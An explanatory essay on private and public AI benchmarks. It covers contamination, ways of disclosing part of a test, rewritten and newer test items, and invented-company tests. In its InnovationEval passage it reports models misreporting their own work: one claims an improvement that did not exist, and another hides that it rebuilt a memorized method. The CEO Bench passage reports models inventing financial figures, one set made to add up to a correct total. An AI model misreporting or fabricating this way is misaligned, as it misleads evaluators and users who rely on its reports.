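In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 blog post for ICLR, Bansal and Maini argue that conflicts of interest are common among companies that build private tests. These companies often sell training data to the developers whose models they rank, which gives them a financial reason to keep those developers happy. Outsiders can't check whether this influences the results.

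Bansal and Maini also describe a bias that can arise without dishonesty. A company's experts may write training examples for one developer and then judge models' answers in the company's private test. Training on those examples fits the developer's model to the experts' preferences, so it will tend to score better than an equally capable rival. Searching the training data for test questions would not reveal this bias, because no questions have leaked.

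This second argument seems the stronger of the two for tests that people grade by preference. It is weaker where software decides whether a bug is fixed, though the experts' habits could still influence which bugs they choose. The financial argument is harder to assess because the incentives conflict. A company that sells training data may want its clients to do well, but it may also want every model to do badly, as with Turing's CompanyBench. A curator would also lose much of its business if developers and readers stopped trusting it. Neither argument shows that any particular ranking is wrong, and secrecy makes such bias hard to prove or disprove.

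Private curators' best reply is that a published test soon stops measuring anything. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason. If a test were published in full, as some critics want, they could inspect it, but it might no longer be worth running.

"Soon" may be too strong, since the SWE-Bench Pro scores showed no clear sign of inflation after about a year in public. More importantly, the reply justifies hiding only the questions and answers still in use. Disclosing who paid for a test, who graded it, how the builders chose the tasks and how many turned out to be faulty would not help a model score higher, and it would answer much of what Bansal and Maini object to.

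### What partial disclosure can recover

Publishing a sample of tasks is the simplest remedy. Epoch has made 12 FrontierMath problems public. Jaffe and Sherburn published the full instructions for one task they did not use, in which the model selects 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. Readers can see from the instructions how precise the rules are and that the task involves training a very small model, with about 33.5 million parameters.

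Builders tend to publish examples they are happy with, so a random sample would be more informative. In the invented version of OPQA, where 8 of the 20 problems are unsolvable, a random sample of three would include at least one unsolvable problem 81% of the time. Outsiders would need the accompanying files to recognize an unsolvable problem, and OpenAI would have to stop using the three problems once they were published.

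Publishing an evaluation's full methods gives away almost nothing secret. Epoch AI publishes code that closely matches what it uses to run FrontierMath. Under its instructions, a model can use up to a million tokens and has to submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. These details help readers understand why two scores differ, but they can't reveal a wrong answer in the answer key. For an institutional evaluation, the most useful addition would be the success rate of people working with only the files the model gets. If OpenAI had measured and published that rate for OPQA, the unsolvable problems would probably have been obvious.

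The owner of a private test could also quietly change it after seeing the results. To guard against this, the owner can publish a dated cryptographic hash of the test, like those that *IBIB* records, before running any model. If the owner later releases the files, anyone can check them against the hash.

The owner can also set this up so that it can reveal one task without revealing the rest:

1. Add a long random string to each task, so that nobody can confirm a guess about its contents, and hash each one separately.
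2. Combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, then repeat with the results until only one hash is left. Publish that one.
3. To reveal a task later, release the task, its random string and the few other hashes needed to recompute the published one. For a set of 338 tasks, nine are enough.

A public lottery held after the hash is published could determine which tasks are revealed, so that the owner can't pick its best ones. Neither the hash nor the lottery shows that the test is any good, since a set with eight unsolvable problems would still have a valid hash.

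Releasing a test after it is retired almost entirely avoids the conflict with secrecy, because the owner no longer needs the questions. OpenAI has stopped using OPQA, so publishing it would not spoil a current test. But it might reveal commercial secrets, since some of the problems affected large training runs. Without releasing the problems, OpenAI could still report how many were unsolvable and why, and recalculate the old scores with those excluded. Epoch gave the equivalent counts for FrontierMath while keeping nearly all the problems private. However, disclosure at retirement comes after people have already relied on the scores.

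An outside body can inspect a whole test while it is still in use. The best recent precedent is a review of a risk report rather than a test. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intend. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

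METR still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So access to the withheld material made a difference, and METR was able to publish an unfavourable conclusion without publishing the examples.

An inspector could do the same for a test like OPQA by taking OpenAI's known solutions and checking whether the files given to the model contained the evidence for each one. Solving all 20 problems afresh would take far too long, since each had occupied a team for more than a day. The inspector could then publish how many problems were faulty and a judgment on whether the rest were a fair selection.

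Readers would have to trust the inspector, and how far they can do so depends largely on the inspector's contract with the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had all the key information. A better contract would let the developer remove confidential details but not conclusions, and let the inspector say when something had been removed.

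## Can public tests that are newly written or generated do the same job?

Newly written or generated tests can stop a model from reciting a memorized answer, and outsiders can usually inspect them. But most become vulnerable to memorization after some time in public, and the tests that might resist it longest tend to be the least like real work.

New tasks don't stay new for long once they are public, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's tasks private. Test builders who want to publish more have tried altering items according to set rules, using items newer than the model, designing items so that having seen them doesn't help, and inventing fictional companies.

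### Altering items by rule

A template is a question with blanks and a rule for working out the answer. The equipment-rental firm could use this one:

*[Name] rents a [machine] for d days at £p a day and pays £f for delivery. What is the total bill?*

The answer is always d × p + f. Filling in the blanks gives as many variants as the firm wants:

| Variant | Answer |
|---|---|
| Priya rents a digger for 4 days at £55 a day and pays £30 for delivery. | £250 |
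| Tom rents a generator for 9 days at £40 a day and pays £25 for delivery. | £385 |
| Elena rents a cement mixer for 12 days at £18 a day and pays £45 for delivery. | £261 |

The template has 47,709 versions, even before the names change, if the number of days runs from 2 to 20, the daily rate from £10 to £90 and the delivery fee from £20 to £50, all in whole numbers. Memorizing "£250" doesn't help a model with the other two variants, but a model that has learned to multiply the first two numbers and add the third will get all 47,709 right.

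The best-known test of this kind, Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 variants of each. Most models scored lower when only the numbers changed. Scores fell by up to 65% when a question included an extra sentence that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. That addition also makes the question harder, so the drop does not measure memorization. School arithmetic no longer challenges the leading models, so the study now matters mainly for its method.

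Changing the numbers in a programming problem isn't enough to make a new test, so *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) keeps the problem's algorithm and replaces the story around it. A language model proposes a setting such as banking or healthcare, gives each input a meaning in that setting, rewrites the problem, and checks that the original solution still fits. For example, a problem about splitting a string into words became one about finding keywords in social-media posts.

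To test whether this defeats memorization, the researchers trained small models on a benchmark's test items. They then gave each model three attempts per problem, either all at the original wording or one at each of three rewrites, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed.

| Model | Fixed test | Rewritten test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, as released | 22% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the test | 82% | 13% |
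| Llama-3.2-3B, as released | 35% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the test | 88% | 24% |

Contamination raised scores by 53 to 60 points on the fixed test but lowered them on the rewritten one, presumably because the extra training had damaged the models' general ability.

The released models also scored 4 or 5 points lower on the rewrites. The originals may have been in their normal training data, but the rewrites may also be harder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites contain enough extra information to confuse a reader. When they checked a sample by hand, 95% of the rewrites were consistent with the original problem, compared with 83% when a weaker model did the rewriting.

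The experiment leaked only the original wording, which is the easiest case for a rewritten test. Training data can also contain reworded test items, which *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls "variant contamination". If the generator is public, anyone can produce such items in bulk. DyCodeEval has 50 settings with 50 contexts each, or 2,500 combinations per problem, so after 60 runs the chance that a combination has repeated is about even. More importantly, all 2,500 have the same solution. A larger model might recognize the original problem despite the new story, although the small models in this experiment evidently did not.

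Anthropic rewrote 100 of CharXiv's questions by hand, changing the correct answers. For instance, a rewritten question might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the rewrites than on the originals, so Anthropic concludes that memorization probably did not contribute meaningfully to the model's score.

The result makes a large effect unlikely, but with 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference could be as much as 10 points, so the original score could still be inflated by several points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the rewritten questions, possibly because the rewrites were slightly easier. That would hide a modest benefit from memorization, as unequal difficulty can in paired public and private sets.

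Some tests are hard to rewrite. Anthropic could not rewrite MMMU-Pro, the image-based test whose score it left out, because only a limited number of the questions had obvious variants of equal difficulty. Most of those questions involved charts and figures, so checking only those would have given a biased picture of the whole test.

### Using items newer than the model

LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming sites such as LeetCode and records when each appeared, so evaluators can score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff. LiveBench takes questions from recent sources, such as the past year's mathematics competitions, and updates the questions regularly. Nobody has to keep these questions secret, and anyone can check them.

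However, the period between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release, when new problems are sure to be clean, is short. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, and the model's system card is dated 1 September. A test that added 30 problems a month would have about 60 from July and August, giving a margin of error of about 13 points on a score near 50%. Evaluators could wait for more problems, but by then the next model may be out. To compare two models on the same clean problems, they can use only those newer than both cutoffs.

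The stated training cutoff may also be inaccurate. Musawi and Lu point out that outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer kept training a model on newer material.

Even if its date is correct, a new question may contain material that models have already seen. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) warn in *C2LEVA* that people reuse existing material in new text. A competition might adapt a problem from an old textbook, for example. For their own benchmark, they screen new text by checking how much probability the open-weight model Llama-3-8B gives to the text's least predictable words. If even those words get a high probability, the model has probably seen the text before. This is a sensible filter, but one small model from 2024 is a poor guide to what a developer trained on in 2026.

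In InnovationEval, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, Owen and Bye tested whether AI models could match a human research result published after the models' training cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The human result to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a January 2026 paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

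On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training. At equal training time, and counting only the work within the task's scope, it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement, though its write-up claimed one. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance.

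GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch finished its write-up, and both showed signs of having memorized details of SDPO. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention this in its own write-up. It had also searched the supplied code for the technique's name while working. Owen and Bye believe that memorization accounts for most of Astra's score, so the task no longer measured discovery for these models.

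But neither newer model matched the original technique, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. Knowing the answer helps less when a model still has to build and tune something than when the answer is a number. This suggests long practical tasks may remain somewhat informative after a leak, although the leak would still give some models an unfair advantage.

Web access undoes this protection, because the model can look up anything published after the cutoff. Epoch therefore had to block the internet, which made the task less like real research, where people read one another's papers. *Into the Unknown* avoided this problem by using unpublished research directions, but that left no human result for comparison.

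### Making exposure useless

Another approach is to assume that models will see the test and aim for a design where this doesn't help them. Musawi and Lu set out four criteria for a "contamination resistant" test. It should measure a real capability, change over time so that contamination gives no advantage, keep the same difficulty as it changes, and take little effort to renew.

Musawi and Lu's example is the Caesar cipher, the letter-shifting code described earlier. An evaluator can easily generate endless new messages, but by their own account, exposure helped GPT-4o. When encoding ordinary English, it got 64% of the messages right with the common shift of 3 and none with a shift of 6 or 9. When decoding such messages, it got 100%, 80% and 68% right with shifts of 3, 6 and 9 respectively. Musawi and Lu suggest that it had trained mainly on decoding. If so, the test did not meet the second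 criterion even though the messages were new, because a model's score depended on which versions of the task it had practised.

Familiarity may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write out the letter substitutions before answering, every readable table it produced was correct, but with a shift of 6 it still got only 10% of the English messages right. It evidently failed to apply the substitutions, perhaps because language models process text in chunks of several letters.

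Both problems would be easy to reduce. An evaluator could drop the shift of 3, and a developer could train on millions of generated ciphers until its model handled every shift. The model would then have a genuine skill at Caesar ciphers, but few people need that skill, and a model allowed to run code could replace it with a few lines of Python. The approach seems to have a general weakness, because exposure to the test is harmless when a short rule produces every answer, and most paid work has no such rule.

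A May 2026 position paper by Al-Lawati and colleagues proposes a different design. It argues that builders should publish tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. The method relies on a difference between how a language model answers and how it trains. As a model reads a question, each layer computes and stores two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values. To write an answer, the model needs only these numbers and the last token's state just before the final layer, but standard training needs the question's text.

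The builder would therefore publish the numbers and the answers but not the questions. For this to work, the published version needs three properties:

- **Irreversibility:** recovering the text is too difficult or expensive to be practical.
- **Equivalence:** a model gives roughly the same answers as it would from the text.
- **Interoperability:** evaluators can convert the numbers for use in a different model.

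Storage looks manageable. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the numbers for 100,000 tokens take up about 50 gigabytes, or 350 megabytes with heavy compression.

The paper argues for this design but does not test it, and irreversibility looks like the weakest part. Researchers have already recovered text from stored keys and values, although their attacks work much less well on many newer architectures. A simpler attack may also be possible, because a model that can use the numbers to answer a question can probably also repeat the question, and models often restate a problem while reasoning. A developer that kept the output could then train on it. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest adding noise to the numbers or keeping the encoding model secret, but noise strong enough to hide the question might also change the answers.

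The design is also a poor fit for institutional work. Al-Lawati and colleagues consider it compatible with single questions such as MMLU's, but much less so with tasks in which an agent's actions change what it sees next, such as editing a file and rerunning a program. Although anyone could download such a test, nobody could read its questions, so outsiders would be no better able to find a faulty one than they are with a private test.

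### Inventing a company

An invented company's records contain facts that exist nowhere else, and the builder can share them without exposing any real customer. *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) describes a commercial example from Turing, a vendor that also built CompanyBench from a real firm's records. The invented firm, Cirrus Sleep, sells sleep products directly to consumers. Its records for its first financial year fill more than 1,100 files, including accounts, contracts, payroll, board papers and internal Slack messages.

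Finance and operations practitioners wrote more than 500 tasks about Cirrus Sleep. The main accounts agree with the bank statements, and payroll agrees with the staff records. Other figures are meant to conflict. For example, the accounts and the sales platform can give different order counts that are both legitimate, and the model has to work out which one a task requires.

Turing gave six models one attempt each at 40 of the tasks and scored the answers against experts' rubrics. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest average, 41.3 out of 100, and the lowest average was 22.9. On half the tasks, no model reached 50. Scores varied widely between tasks, and the same model could get 83.3 on one and zero on another. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the margin of error on its average is about 8 points, so the ranking of models with similar averages is unreliable.

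Some of the mistakes would be dangerous in a real finance department. One model had to reconcile a revenue adjustment that the company recorded only by month, and it invented a breakdown by order, with plausible order numbers. Another made up monthly customer figures that added up to the correct annual total, so a check of the total would have missed the fabrication. Weichsel reports that the rubrics caught it because they also graded where the figures came from.

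Weichsel calls the data "contamination-proof by construction". The claim is fair for the facts, at least at first, since no model could have read about Cirrus Sleep before Turing invented it. But it is too strong for the test as a whole, because Turing builds these companies to train models as well as to evaluate them. A developer might buy practice tasks set in the same company, or in another one that the same experts wrote. Publishing the test would also expose it to contamination, as with any other test.

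The more serious limitation is that the builders decide how messy the company is. Suppose a model averages 60 on tasks with consistent records and 20 on tasks with conflicting ones. If *m* is the share of tasks with conflicts, its overall score is 60 − 40*m*, which is 52 if 20% of the tasks have conflicts and 36 if 60% do. Only a builder who knows how often records conflict in real companies can say which score is more realistic. As with CompanyBench, Turing has a commercial reason to make the work hard.

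The billing firm could help by going through 200 old tickets, counting how many had missing or contradictory records, and publishing only that rate for test builders to match. The tests would then contain such problems about as often as real tickets do, but not the same kinds of problems. Builders tend to plant contradictions that a careful reader can resolve, because otherwise they could not grade the answer. In a real company, a contradiction may be impossible to resolve because the only person who knew why two figures differed has left.

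### How the approaches compare

The ratings below are judgments about typical examples of each approach.

| Approach | New facts | New type of task | Realism | Openness | Cost | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items altered by rule | Few | No | Same as the original test | High | Low by program, higher by hand | Long against recall, short against practice |
| Items newer than the cutoff | Many, at first | Sometimes | Low for contest puzzles, higher for research | High | Constant upkeep | Months |
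| Exposure made useless | Few | Rarely | Low | High for ciphers, low for encoded questions | Low for ciphers, unknown for encoded questions | Long in theory |
| Invented company | Nearly all | Rarely | Medium | High if the builder publishes it | High at first, then lower per task | Until publication, then new companies |
| Institutional evaluation | Many | Sometimes | High | Low | High, including legal review | Until a leak |

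Institutional evaluations are rated "sometimes" on new types of task because unpublished research is less familiar than common work such as fixing bugs. Some people would rate them higher, but using private records for common work makes only the facts new, not the type of task. InnovationEval is also rated "sometimes", for items newer than the cutoff.

The "high" rating for realism is also debatable. Institutional tasks start as real work, but builders then discard some kinds of it, such as large fixes at Google and changes at Meta that came from several conversations. An invented company could include those kinds of work, so some of its tasks may resemble difficult office work more closely than the real tasks that survive filtering. Even so, the builder of an institutional evaluation does not have to guess what problems a company has.

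When a test uses an invented company, its owner decides how much to publish. Turing could publish all of Cirrus Sleep's files because no customer's privacy is at stake, but it offers sample tasks only on request. In practice, outsiders can inspect CEO Bench about as little as CompanyBench, even though only CompanyBench contains another firm's business records.

Li and colleagues distinguish between renewing a test's data and protecting it. Renewal works as long as unseen material is available, but it is expensive to maintain and difficult in fields where new material is scarce. Protection needs little upkeep but is worthless once someone breaks it. Institutional evaluations can use both, since a working organization produces new bugs and decisions anyway. The organization still has to pay staff to turn this material into tasks, and a small firm may not produce enough suitable material to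 replace a test every few months.
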